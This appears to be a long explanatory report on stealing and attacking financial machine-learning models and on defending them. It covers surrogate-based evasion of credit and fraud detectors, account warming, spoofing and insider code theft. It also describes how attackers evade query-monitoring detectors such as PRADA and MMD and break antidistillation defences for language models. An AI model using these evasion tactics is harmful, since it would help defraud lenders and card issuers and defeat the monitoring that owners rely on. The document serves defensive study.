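| Attack designed on | XGBoost | Random forest | STG |
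|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 67.9% | 64.6% | 66.0% |
| The model itself | 10.3% | 27.5% | 52.6% |
| VIME | 10.2% | 6.5% | 62.1% |
| RLN | 11.8% | 7.8% | 63.7% |
| XGBoost | – | 39.2% | 63.8% |
| Random forest | 42.1% | – | 63.8% |
| STG | 58.5% | 55.4% | – |

Attacks designed on VIME, a neural network, did as much damage to XGBoost as direct attacks did, and much more damage to the random forest. This is probably because the attack could use VIME's gradients but had to search tree models by trial and error. A fraudster who steals a lender's tree model may therefore do better by training a neural network to imitate it and designing the attack on that network.

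A similar architecture did not guarantee a good surrogate. XGBoost and random forests both consist of trees, but VIME was a better surrogate for each of them than they were for each other. STG resisted every transferred attack and was also the worst surrogate for both tree models.

These results probably favour the attacker. The researchers trained the surrogates on data from the same source as the targets, so the closest real equivalent is a thief who has the lender's loan records. Transfer was also weaker on their other data sets. On the phishing website data, XGBoost correctly classified at least 46.6% of the dangerous sites under every transferred attack, compared with 16.3% under a direct attack.

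The results also seem to conflict with *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), which reported that neural networks and logistic regression could serve as surrogates for every type of model tested except decision trees. But the earlier attackers had to train their surrogates on the tree's outputs, and in tests by Papernot's team, such surrogates matched a decision tree on at most 63% of digits. Trees seem harder to imitate by querying than to fool with a surrogate trained on the same data.

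Attacks designed on a simple surrogate can succeed against a more complex model. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) tested attacks on language models that classify network traffic. Attacks designed on a logistic regression succeeded 50.5% of the time, and those designed on XGBoost 50.1%. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) reports that card-fraud models are also vulnerable to attacks transferred from other models.

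### The Proofpoint case

In 2019, researchers showed they could copy part of Proofpoint's commercial spam filter. The filter wrote its scores into email headers, the technical lines most people never read. According to MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, an attacker could collect these scores, train a copy of the model and use it to write malicious emails that would score well.

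An attacker could get scores by emailing addresses that didn't exist. If the customer's own mail server returned the message, the returned copy included the headers, which contained the scores. Each of these emails therefore worked as a query that returned a full score, even though the product was only meant to deliver or block mail.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) acknowledged that the flaw affected all versions of its Email Protection product but rated its severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. The company said it updated its spam rules every five minutes and that the vast majority of customers also used a second engine, which adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient. It added that the copied score was an intermediate one that the product didn't use directly to block spam. It advised customers to reject mail to invalid addresses and said they could also remove the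 scores from the headers.

The second engine is probably the strongest part of this reply, because an email designed to get past a copy of one engine may still be caught by the other. The frequent updates are less convincing on their own, because a small change to the rules may leave most of the model's weaknesses in place, just as last year's version of the lender's model was still good enough to get a fraudster a loan. Neither the catalogue entry nor the reply includes an estimate of how many malicious emails would have got through with both engines running, so the case shows that copying was possible but not how much it helped.

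### Inferring the training data

A copy can also help an attacker learn about the people whose records were used to train the model. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. A model's predictions are often more confident for records it was trained on, so an unusually confident prediction is a clue. A successful attack on a lender's model could reveal that someone once had a loan with that lender.

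*RADEP* (2025), a paper on defences against extraction, mentions membership inference as one possible use of a stolen model. The attacker can run the test on the copy as often as they like without the lender noticing. An exact copy leaks as much as the original does. A surrogate probably leaks less, because it was trained on the model's answers rather than the original records. A logistic model with 31 parameters fitted to many thousands of loans is likely to reveal very little about any one borrower, so the risk is greater for large neural networks trained on few records.

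## What model theft means for fraud, credit and trading models

In *Breaking the Bank* (2019), Michelle Cantos of the American security company FireEye assessed how criminals and hostile states might attack the AI tools that financial firms use. She wrote that some attacks require a copy of the model, which an attacker could get by reverse engineering it or breaking into the pipeline that produced it. She judged the risk of disruptive attacks on these tools low because few attackers had the technology, but expected attacks to become more likely as the tools spread.

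The table lists the five uses of AI she examined. The last column is an inference from how each attack works.

| Use of AI | Attack described | Risk in 2019 | Does the attacker need a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading news and social media to guide trades | Spread false information | High | No |
| Choosing investments or trading automatically | Flood the market with misleading trades | Moderate | No, but a copy would help in choosing the trades |
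| Spotting insider trading and theft by staff | Make illegal activity look normal | Low | Often |
| Simulating trades before making them | Corrupt the training data | Low | No, but the attacker must know when the firm trains the model |
| Assessing the risk or value of a company | Corrupt the training data | Low | No, but the attacker must be able to influence the data |

Cantos rated the risk highest where an attacker doesn't need a copy of the model. In her real examples, the attackers didn't have to know how anyone's model worked. In April 2013, the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported an attack on the White House, and share prices plunged. In February 2015, Russian hackers reportedly used malware called Corkow to place $500 million of trades at off-market rates, which briefly disrupted the exchange rate between the dollar and the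 rouble.

Her discussion of fraud detection is about dishonest employees and doesn't cover the models that screen card payments and loan applications. Researchers have since tested those models more directly.

### What an attacker can't change

An attacker has much less freedom to alter a loan application than an image, which usually stays plausible even if every pixel is changed slightly. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compares attacks on neural networks for tabular data, including a credit model trained on about 915,000 loans from the American lender Lending Club. It treats 19 of the credit model's inputs as fixed because the lender controls them, and lists about ten rules that link inputs to each other. It also notes that a lender may compute further inputs that the applicant never sees, and may reject any application whose figures contradict each other.

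These rules can block an attack completely. In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (2020), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues tested a major bank's overdraft approval system. Standard attacks produced many altered applications that fooled the model, but every one broke a rule about which values can occur together.

The researchers then wrote a genetic search for applications that would fool the model, obey the rules and obtain as large an overdraft as possible. It found thousands of valid applications that the model wrongly accepted. When the researchers retrained the model on these applications, the attack stopped working. A fraudster could probably run such a search only on a copy, so a stolen credit model may be most useful for finding the rare false applications that are believable.

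Even a white-box attack does much less damage when it can change only what an applicant controls. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* measures the damage using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random repaid loan as safer than a random unpaid one. Its models started with higher AUCs than those in the previous section. In a preliminary test to choose the attack strength, PGD could change any input and cut the AUC from about 0.90 to 0.74. In the main experiment, PGD could change only a few inputs, such as income and debt-to-income ratio, and the AUC fell only to about 0.87.

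The restricted attack still moved decisions in the applicant's favour. The number of defaults predicted by the logistic regression fell by about 7%, from 17,232 to 15,947. Random errors in the same kinds of input reduced the AUC by a similar amount, but they increased the number of predicted defaults. A copy of the model therefore helps a fraudster work out which way to change the figures, since changing them at random makes a refusal more likely.

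This experiment probably still overstates what an applicant can do. Besides income and the debt ratio, the attack could change the applicant's credit card balance and the share of the credit limit in use. A lender usually gets both from a credit bureau, so the applicant would have to pay off the cards, not just claim to have done so. Another weakness is that the Lending Club data contain only loans the lender had already approved, so the models learn which of these borrowers repaid, not how the lender decided whom to accept.

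### Why payment history matters

Fraud models are harder to fool because many of their inputs depend on what happened before the payment. Suppose a card issuer calculates this score for each payment, and blocks the payment if the score is above zero:

score = 0.02·amount + 1.5·(amount ÷ the card's average payment) − 7

A fraudster steals the formula and three cards. The largest payment that passes is different for each card.

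| Card's average payment | Largest payment that passes |
|---|---|
| 20 | 73 |
| 50 | 140 |
| 200 | 254 |

A fraudster who knew the three averages could take 467 in total. Without them, an exact copy of the model isn't enough to find the limit for any one card. Charging 140 to each card would bring in 280, because the issuer would block the first payment and probably the card as well. Charging 73 to each would be safe but bring in only 219. Real models also use the shop's history, the time since the last payment and many other such inputs.

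A fraudster can sometimes create a suitable history. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), a paper on detecting risky payments, describes "account warming", in which someone builds up normal-looking activity on an account before misusing it. In the example above, a few large but harmless payments would raise the card's average and therefore its limit. A copy would show how many payments this takes, but the fraudster would still have to make them.

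Fraudsters also have an advantage over most attackers of image models, because their payments don't have to look normal to a person. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) note in *FRAUD-RLA* that investigators see only the few payments that the system scores as most suspicious. A strange payment that gets a low score may never reach an investigator.

### What a stolen credit model adds

The best comparison of attacks with and without the target model comes from Djilani and colleagues, who used the same Lending Club data. The previous section gave their results for boosted trees, random forests and one neural network. The table below covers six other models: four ordinary neural networks and two tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. Developers train tabular foundation models in advance on artificial tables. The models can then use a set of example records to make predictions without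 further training.

As before, each figure is the share of the attacked class that the model still classified correctly, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

| Target | No attack | Attack designed on the target | Best surrogate | Worst surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 68.1% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 58.0% |
| TabNet | 67.5% | 0.3% | 5.5% | 58.9% |
| TabTransformer | 70.2% | 5.6% | 14.1% | 59.4% |
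| VIME | 67.1% | 2.8% | 7.9% | 56.4% |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.6% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 52.1% |
| TabICL | 59.6% | 10.1% | 8.8% | 52.2% |

The attack worked almost as well with the best surrogate as with the target itself, but lost most of its effect with the worst. An attacker who has only surrogates can find out which one is best only by sending test applications to the lender. Stealing the model removes this uncertainty, and removing it is probably worth more to a fraudster than the small gain over the best surrogate.

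Foundation models also make it easier to build a surrogate, because the attacker doesn't have to train anything, though they still need up to 10,000 example records. Attacks designed on one such model, TabPFNv2, cut the random forest's figure from 64.6% to 30.8%, close to the 27.5% that a direct attack achieved. Against XGBoost they fell further short of a direct attack, cutting its figure from 67.9% to 32.7%, compared with 10.3% for the direct attack.

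The attacker may not need the lender's own records either. Djilani and colleagues attacked one foundation model using another copy of it, and the attack worked better with a larger set of other loans from the same source, Lending Club, than with a sample of the records the target had used. An attacker would still need loans that resemble the lender's, and few lenders have published as many as Lending Club.

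Other comparisons are weaker. Kazoom and colleagues report that their attack, which uses only a model's decisions, succeeded 95.7% to 97.4% of the time against six common types of tabular model. They list these rates beside 96.8% and 79.8% for two earlier white-box attacks. Those attacks were on neural networks, so the comparison doesn't show that an attacker who sees only decisions can do as well as one who has the model.

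An owner can also train a model to resist attacks, which makes a stolen copy less useful. Simonetto and colleagues tested this method, called adversarial training, on five neural networks for the credit data, giving the attacker full access to each one.

| Model | Ordinary training: no attack | Ordinary training: under attack | Adversarial training: no attack | Adversarial training: under attack |
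|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For TabTransformer and RLN, adversarial training removed most of the advantage an attacker gets from having the model. It barely helped VIME, and it made STG and TabNet miss most or all of the cases they were supposed to catch. Djilani and colleagues report 81.5% under attack for an adversarially trained STG on the same data, so the result depends heavily on how the owner trains the model. A lender that retrains a model this way should check its ordinary performance before relying on it.

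### What a stolen fraud model adds

Fewer studies cover fraud detection, partly because banks keep their data confidential. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) found only a few papers on attacking fraud detection systems.

The most relevant study is *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), by Carminati, Santini and colleagues. They used two sets of real bank data and varied how much the attacker knew about the detector. An attacker without full knowledge trained a surrogate model, called the Oracle, and designed payments to get past it. Between 60% and 100% of the attacks succeeded, depending mainly on the detector. Knowing more made no significant difference until the attacker knew everything about the system.

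If this holds for other banks, a partial leak, such as a list of the model's inputs, helps a fraudster much less than the complete model. But a fraudster may not need either, because success rates were already high without full knowledge. Lunghi and colleagues note that the data used to train the Oracle can be old or come from another bank, as long as its customers behave similarly.

For this attack, though, the fraudster must see the victim's past payments, for instance by infecting the victim's computer or phone with a banking Trojan, malware that spies on online banking. Lunghi and colleagues argue that this is much harder than stealing a card and would limit the number of victims. If the detector also uses the history of the shop's payment terminal, the fraudster would have to know or control that too.

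Their own attack, FRAUD-RLA, needs neither the victim's history nor a copy of the detector. The fraudster has many stolen cards and uses a program to choose details of each payment, such as the amount. The program records whether the detector accepts the payment and gradually favours the kinds that get through. The researchers compared it with an imitation attack, which mimics the statistical pattern of genuine payments and needs a sample of them.

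The simulated payments in the table come from a program that generates customers, shops and frauds. The real payments were made by card in Europe in September 2013. The figures are average success rates from the first payment onwards.

| Data and detector | First 300 frauds | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best imitation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, histories hidden: random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
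| Simulated, histories hidden: neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| Real, half the inputs hidden and a quarter fixed: random forest | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
| Real, half the inputs hidden and a quarter fixed: neural network | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

On the simulated data, the two detectors performed almost identically on ordinary frauds, missing nearly a fifth of them, but they differed greatly in how well they blocked the fraudster's repeated attempts. After 4,000 attempts against the random forest, the fraudster's success rate was still only 28%. If the issuer cancels a card after every blocked payment, those attempts would use up about 2,880 cards. The first 300 attempts against the neural network would use up about 60.

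Hiding the card and shop histories also reduced the fraudster's success. When the fraudster could set every input, imitating 1,000 genuine payments gave an 85% success rate against the random forest, and using the entire training set raised it only to 86%. The rate fell to 26% when the fraudster could not control the inputs based on those histories. Stolen payment records are therefore much less useful against a model that relies on such histories.

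The figures probably exaggerate the threat to a real bank. Lunghi and colleagues used a simplified detector that didn't change during the attack, and half of the payments in their data were fraudulent. They did not test a fraudster with a stolen model, so the study can't show how many of the lost cards a copy would save.

Fraudsters use trial and error on live systems. *TRIDENT-Seq* examines 2,880 labelled payment histories and identifies a group of 374, most of them attempts to get past risk controls. In this group, the typical gap between a response from the system and the next adjusted attempt was 4.8 minutes, compared with 22.8 hours outside it. Within the group, 95.6% of the adjusted attempts were at the same shop. In one history, the person tried a new card on the same device after the first refusal, then changed both card and device after the second, but kept the same internet address.

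The researchers chose this group because it stood out, so the figures don't measure how common such behaviour is. An issuer would lose the kind of warning seen here if the fraudster tested payments on a copy instead.

### Misleading trading models

A trading model reads data that anyone in the market can influence. Suppose a model buys a share whenever bids make up more than 60% of the shares on order. There are bids for 5,000 shares and offers to sell 4,000, so bids make up 55.6%. Someone who adds a bid for slightly over 1,000 shares will push this above 60% and make the model buy.

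With a copy, the attacker knows that bidding for 1,000 shares is enough, so they don't have to bid for, say, 3,000 to be safe. At $50 a share, this reduces the amount of stock they risk having to buy from $150,000 to $50,000. Other traders may still accept the bid before the attacker can cancel it. Placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, a practice called spoofing, is also illegal in the United States.

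Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues studied this kind of attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2020). They designed extra orders, limited in size and cost, that made price-prediction models predict wrongly. The attacker must trade in the same market as the target and act very quickly. The most precise version of the attack also requires the model's gradients, and therefore a copy of the model. A real attacker must also choose orders before seeing what everyone else will do.

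In *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020), Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues assumed an attacker who secretly alters price data on its way to the trading system, rather than trading to mislead the model. They prepared one small pattern of changes in advance and added it to later market data. The pattern fooled three trading algorithms, and it worked even when the attacker designed it without access to the target.

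This attack avoids the cost of placing orders and doesn't require a stolen model, but the attacker has to break into the data feed or the firm's network. Someone with that much access might also be able to copy the model, or place trades directly as the Corkow attackers reportedly did.

Models that trade on news are vulnerable to anyone who can influence their input. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (2026), Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov tested a simulated trading system that combined price forecasts with a language model's interpretation of headlines. They replaced letters in company names with lookalikes from other alphabets, so that the model failed to recognise the company, or added text that was invisible to people but included in the model's input. Changing headlines on a single day reduced the system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points in a test covering 14 months.

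The attacker in this test had no access to the trading system but had to be able to change the headlines it received. The 17.7 points are the worst result, not a typical one. A simple filter for hidden text and unusual characters should stop these tricks, but it wouldn't stop a false story in ordinary text, like the one about the White House.

In 2007 and 2008, two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, made money by working out how the American firm Timber Hill's trading algorithm behaved. They noticed that it adjusted its prices by the same amount after a trade of any size. They could therefore raise the price with several small purchases and then sell a larger number of shares to the algorithm at the higher price.

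An Oslo court convicted both men of market manipulation in 2010, but Norway's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2012. They had learned the one rule they needed by trading with the system, without breaking into anything or training a surrogate. This is much like extraction on a very small scale.

### Staff who took trading code

Employees committed the best-documented thefts from trading firms. Trading code isn't always a model in the sense used here, because it may contain the software that runs a strategy but not its learned parameters. A thief who takes both has the complete model. The table gives four American cases.

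| Person and firm | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Aleynikov, Goldman Sachs | Uploaded over 500,000 lines of high-speed trading code to a server in Germany in 2009, before joining a new trading firm | Federal conviction reversed in 2012; separate New York conviction upheld in 2018 |
| Samarth Agrawal, Société Générale | Printed high-speed trading code and took the pages home while arranging to join a competitor | Three years in prison; conviction upheld in 2013 |
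| Yihao Pu, Citadel and an earlier employer | Copied files used for automated trading | Pleaded guilty in 2014; an appeals court overturned his three-year sentence in 2016 and ordered a new one |
| Zhengquan Zhang, KCG | Accused of copying millions of files, including trading code | Federal charges in 2017 |

Aleynikov spent about a year in prison before the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed his conviction. The court held that code sent over the internet was not a physical "good" under the law on stolen property, and that Goldman's system fell outside the trade secrets law because the bank did not intend to sell it. It did not find that he had been free to take the code. Later in 2012, Congress extended the trade secrets law to products and services that a company uses internally.

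New York prosecutors then charged him under state law. A jury convicted him on one count in 2015. The judge threw out the verdict, but a higher court restored it. In 2018, New York's highest court agreed that the code on the German server was a tangible copy because it took up physical space on the machine.

Agrawal's case went differently partly because he had printed the code, and the federal court that had freed Aleynikov ruled that printed pages were physical goods. The two men had taken similar code for similar reasons, so their different outcomes show how poorly the law of the time fitted this kind of theft.

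Pu's case shows that taking a firm's code doesn't guarantee a profit. He traded for himself using the stolen files and lost about $40,000. He lacked much of what had made the files valuable at the firms, such as fast connections to the exchanges and staff who maintained the strategies. The Seventh Circuit overturned his sentence because the trial judge had based it on a multimillion-dollar loss without establishing that Pu had intended to cause one.

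The concern in these cases was mainly competition. Aleynikov and Agrawal were moving to competitors, and Pu wanted to trade for himself. At Aleynikov's bail hearing in 2009, a prosecutor warned that someone who knew how to use Goldman's program could manipulate markets with it, but the charges were about taking the code. The same files could help a competitor learn how Goldman's system makes money and help a manipulator learn how it reacts to other people's orders.

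The case of Jian Wu, a researcher at the hedge fund firm Two Sigma, is about tampering, not theft. In September 2025, federal prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused him of secretly changing at least 14 of the firm's trading models between 2021 and 2023. According to the SEC, he altered settings that controlled how far his models' forecasts had to differ from those of the firm's existing models, which made his work seem more successful and raised his pay.

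Two Sigma had already agreed in January 2025 to pay $90 million in penalties for failing to fix the weakness, and had repaid $165 million to funds and accounts that lost money. The SEC found that the firm had known for years that many employees could change the stored settings. Wu was authorised to work on the models, so restricting downloads would not have prevented the changes. An assessor should therefore check who can alter a model separately from who can copy it.

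### The 2019 forecast in 2026

None of the incidents described here involved someone stealing a copy of a bank's model and using it to attack that bank. The Microsoft exercise comes closest in method, but the attackers were Microsoft's own staff and the target was a system that allocated computing resources. The Norwegian traders attacked a real financial system, but without a copy. Other known attackers relied on stolen cards, false news or access to trading systems, all of which are probably easier to get than a fraud or credit model.

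Cantos predicted that attack methods would become more available, and they have. Simonetto and colleagues published a software library with more than 200 trained models and a ready-made attack that works within the rules of tabular data. Someone who steals a credit-scoring neural network no longer has to invent an attack on it, but would still have to write down the lender's rules and work out the hidden inputs.

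Her prediction that attacks on financial AI would become more likely is harder to check. PYMNTS's *Google Thwarts First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit* (2026) notes that Google's threat researchers have reported model extraction attacks, which they describe as theft of intellectual property. Such reports show that model theft happens, but they don't show that thieves are using the copies to defraud banks.

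A bank might also fail to recognise such an attack, because a false application prepared using a copy of its model would look like any other bad loan. Banks have little reason to publish the cases they do recognise, so the lack of a public example is weak evidence that the risk is low. The fact that fraudsters have cheaper methods is better evidence, but only while those methods keep working.

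## Limiting and detecting extraction through queries

RAND's *Model Extraction* rates extraction as relatively easy when the owner has no access controls or query limits. An owner can usually start by reducing what the model returns, since this often affects honest users little. The next steps are to limit access and then to add monitoring. Altering the model's answers is a last resort, because some honest users will receive the altered answers too.

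### Returning less

An attacker learns much less from a decision than from a score. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, while a score in whole percentages carries up to 6.7 bits. Specifying 31 parameters to about three digits each takes roughly 310 bits, so an attacker who starts with no idea of the values needs at least 310 decisions, or 47 rounded scores, whatever method they use. The earlier estimate for copying a 30-feature credit model from decisions was about twice the 310-decision minimum.

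Fraud models reveal even less per answer. If a model blocks one payment in a hundred, its answer to an ordinary payment carries 0.08 bits of information on average, and the minimum rises to about 3,800 payments. An attacker can learn more from each payment by sending ones that score close to the blocking threshold, but has to find the threshold first.

Hiding scores does less to protect neural networks. In *PRADA* (2018), Juuti, Szyller and colleagues found that copies of image classifiers trained on the target's probabilities agreed with it about as often as copies trained only on its labels. But attacks designed using the copies trained on probabilities worked better against the target. A card company that uses a neural network may therefore make fraud harder by hiding scores, even if a rival could still copy the model.

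The owner also has to check that scores don't leak elsewhere, as Proofpoint's did in email headers. A lender should check what its partners' software actually receives, including error messages and logs. If a partner needs a score to set an interest rate, the lender could calculate the rate itself and send only that, although the rate still gives a rough indication of the score.

### Limiting access

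Suppose an attack takes 10,000 queries and the owner allows each account 100 a day. An attacker with one account needs 100 days, but an attacker with 100 accounts needs only one, so the quota protects the model only if accounts are hard to get. The table uses invented prices of $1 for an account that requires only an email address and $100 for one that requires a stolen identity.

| Accounts | Days needed | Cost at $1 per account | Cost at $100 per account |
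|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $1 | $100 |
| 10 | 10 | $10 | $1,000 |
| 100 | 1 | $100 | $10,000 |

Identity checks make the one-day attack a hundred times as expensive in this example. The attacker can reduce that expense by waiting, but can't reduce a charge for each query that way. At $0.10 per query, the attack costs $1,000 however many accounts the attacker uses. The charge would also deter honest people who use a free eligibility check to compare lenders.

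Quotas don't protect small models from business partners, since an honest broker may need more scores in a day than the 31 it takes to copy a 30-feature logistic model. They are more useful against the public. If the lender in that example allowed each verified person three eligibility checks a month, collecting 620 decisions in a month would take 207 people. But an honest applicant who corrects a mistake and then tries two different loan amounts might also run out of checks.

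### Detecting an attack from one account

The detector PRADA flags accounts whose queries are unusually spaced. For each new query, it measures the distance to the nearest earlier query that got the same answer. Juuti and colleagues expected an honest customer's distances to roughly follow a bell curve. An attacker who generates queries tends to space them at controlled distances, which produces spikes in the distribution. Once an account has sent more than 100 queries, PRADA applies the Shapiro-Wilk test, a standard statistical test, and raises an alarm if the distances fit a bell curve poorly.

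PRADA detected the surrogate attack by Papernot's team after 120 queries to a model that reads handwritten digits. The attacker had switched from natural to artificial images after the first 100. PRADA took 5,560 queries to detect the line-search attack by Tramèr's team, which is a slow way to copy a neural network.

PRADA raised false alarms on 0% to 0.6% of blocks of 50 honest queries, depending on the model and the alarm threshold. At the 0.6% rate, a customer who sent 6,000 queries would have about an even chance of triggering at least one alarm if the alarms were independent. They probably cluster in particular kinds of use instead. At the strictest setting, PRADA raised many alarms on a simulated car that photographed the same road sign repeatedly as it approached.

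An attacker who knows how PRADA works can add dummy queries to make the distances look normal. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes three to ten times as many dummy queries as useful ones, for example 14,274 dummies to hide 1,600 useful queries. The real number could be higher, because they calculated the distances the attacker would need but didn't make images that produced them, and several simple ways of making such images failed. Spreading the attack over several accounts is much easier. With 17 accounts, an attacker could send all 1,600 useful queries without any account reaching 100 queries, so PRADA would never run its test.

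*D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA also misses attacks that use natural images from another data set, and some that generate images from scratch. *FlowGuard* (2026), a defence for intrusion detectors in energy systems, learns what ordinary inputs look like and flags any query that seems unlikely, whichever account sent it, so spreading queries over many accounts doesn't help the attacker. It would probably not catch a broker who copies a credit model using real applications.

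PRADA would also miss a ten-query search for an income cut-off, but a lender can catch it with a simple rule that flags repeat applications with different incomes.

### Finding an attack spread over many accounts

Detectors designed for images often work poorly on text. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) finds that their assumptions don't carry over directly to language models. Its detector, MMD, compares a window of recent traffic, which can come from many users, with past windows of honest traffic.

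*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested MMD, PRADA and a third detector, SEAT, on batches of 50 queries to a language model. MMD and SEAT flagged every batch from an attack that generates queries from templates and follow-up questions. When the attacker instead took most queries from real chat logs, MMD flagged none, and SEAT and PRADA flagged 5%. PRADA also flagged one of the four honest batches. Four batches are too few to measure a false-alarm rate, because a detector that flagged none of them could still flag up to half of all honest batches.

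An owner can often link an attacker's accounts through payment details, devices or network addresses. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) examines what the owner can still detect when it cannot link the accounts. The study used logs of real chatbot conversations and treated each internet address as an account. In each simulated campaign, 50 accounts together sent about 1,640 queries a week, and none sent more than a typical user did.

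Khilar's most reliable detector flags a group of accounts whose topics all differ from the previous month's traffic in the same direction, regardless of how unusual each account is by itself. The table shows how often it raised an alarm in 17 weeks of data that Khilar had not used to design it. The last column shows how much a small language model improved on school maths problems after training on 3,000 queries of each kind.

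| What the accounts sent | Weeks with an alarm | Improvement in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Maths questions from a public data set | 100% | 10.4 points |
| The same, with half replaced by ordinary prompts | 57% | 7.6 points |
| Real users' prompts, chosen to include more maths | 4% | 2.2 points |
| Maths test questions from ten honest customers' accounts | 100% | – |

The detector raised false alarms in 1.9% of weeks without a campaign, or about once a year. But the last row shows that it detects coordination, not theft, so it cannot distinguish an attacker from a company that tests a model from ten accounts.

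In this experiment, the best campaign that no detector caught improved the copy only 42% as much as the obvious campaign did. This may not apply when the attacker starts with a more capable model, because ordinary-looking prompts worked just as well when the model being trained already had the skill and only had to learn the style of answer.

The test was also much easier than real monitoring. The attacker's accounts made up 14% to 50% of those in each window, whereas 50 accounts among 100,000 customers would be 0.05%. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably without too many false alarms. An attacker who started slowly could also get the campaign included in the detector's baseline for normal activity, which cut detection from 98% of weeks to 32%. If the attacker passes on real customers' questions, as Anthropic says Moonshot did, the queries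 may look no different from ordinary ones.

Query monitoring may be more useful for extending an investigation than for starting one. When Khilar's method began with 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found 96% to 100% of them. This result assumed that the owner knew how many accounts to look for and could set the alarm threshold with hindsight.

Khilar also simulated a more active test, in which the owner slows down a suspicious group at random times and checks whether its work moves to other accounts. The test took about three months and caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged honest teams with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time.

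### Altering the answers

An owner who suspects an account of extracting a model can send it misleading answers to corrupt the copy. Juuti and colleagues suggest returning the second or third most likely class. A credit model has only two answers, approve or refuse, so the lender would have to refuse someone it should approve or approve someone it should refuse. If the suspicion was mistaken, an honest applicant would get the wrong decision.

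A milder method changes the scores but leaves the decisions unchanged. *D-ADD* notes that this gives almost no protection, because the attacker can ignore the scores and train on the decisions.

Stronger noise affects decisions near the threshold. Suppose the invented lender adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to p before comparing it with 0.20. An applicant with a p of 0.195 would be refused about 40% of the time. If the lender also returned the noisy scores, an attacker could repeat a query 100 times and average the results, reducing the typical error to 0.002. Zhao and colleagues note that balancing protection against accuracy is particularly difficult in high-stakes uses.

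Language models offer more room for this kind of defence, because they can express the same answer in many ways. One method, antidistillation sampling, uses a small stand-in for the copier's model to estimate which words would make the answer worse training material, and favours those words. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method reduces a copy's accuracy on school maths problems by about 40% when the owner accepts a 20% drop in the original's accuracy.

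That result assumes the copier trains on the answers exactly as they arrive. Libon and colleagues found that just cleaning up the answers first made the copy significantly more accurate. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained the copy further by rewarding correct answers, which is a normal stage in building such models.

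| Strength of the alteration | Loss of accuracy in the original | Effect on the copy after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | Almost none |
| Mild | 30% | Almost none |
| High | 86% | Still harmful |

Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial service. They used very small models, so the exact figures may not apply to large ones. They also tested showing users only a summary of the model's reasoning, a common commercial defence. After further training, copies made with the help of summaries improved about as much as copies made from the full reasoning.

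Other research also finds that these defences look better against simple copiers. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Allouah and colleagues report that defended answers reveal substantially more to a copier who gives extra weight to the most useful ones. *DistillGuard* (2026) tests only the simplest copier. Its results are an upper bound on how effective the defences are, since a more sophisticated copier can only do better, although the paper calls them a lower bound.

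Some defences have survived limited tests against copiers who adapt. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), Ma and colleagues rewrite a model's reasoning before users see it. The defence still worked when the copier focused on the most informative steps. But when Liu and colleagues tested it independently, it lowered the copies' average accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points.

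*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) alters the style of the model's answers. The altered style still harmed the copy after the attacker paraphrased the answers with DIPPER, an older rewriting program, but this is weak evidence that the defense would work against an attacker who rewrites them with a modern language model.

### Proving theft afterwards

An owner who suspects that a model is a copy can try to prove it. One way is to look for a watermark, a secret pattern that the owner planted in the original model's answers and that a model trained on them will learn. For a classifier, the pattern can be a small set of inputs that always get a deliberately odd answer. The owner sends the same inputs to the suspect model and counts how many of its answers match.

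Suppose there are 20 marked inputs, and an unrelated model has a 10% chance of giving the odd answer to each. The owner decides to claim theft if the suspect model matches on eight or more. The table shows how often different models would reach that threshold.

| Suspect model | Chance of matching on each input | Chance of eight or more matches |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 10% | 0.04% |
| Copy that learned much of the watermark | 50% | 87% |
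| Copy after an attempt to remove the watermark | 30% | 23% |

An unrelated model would therefore fail the test about once in 2,400 times. The share of accusations that are wrong can be higher, because an owner who tests 1,000 unrelated models has about a one-in-three chance of accusing at least one. The calculation depends on the 10%, which the owner has to measure on models known to be independent. If two lenders train on similar loans, their models may make the same odd decisions without any copying.

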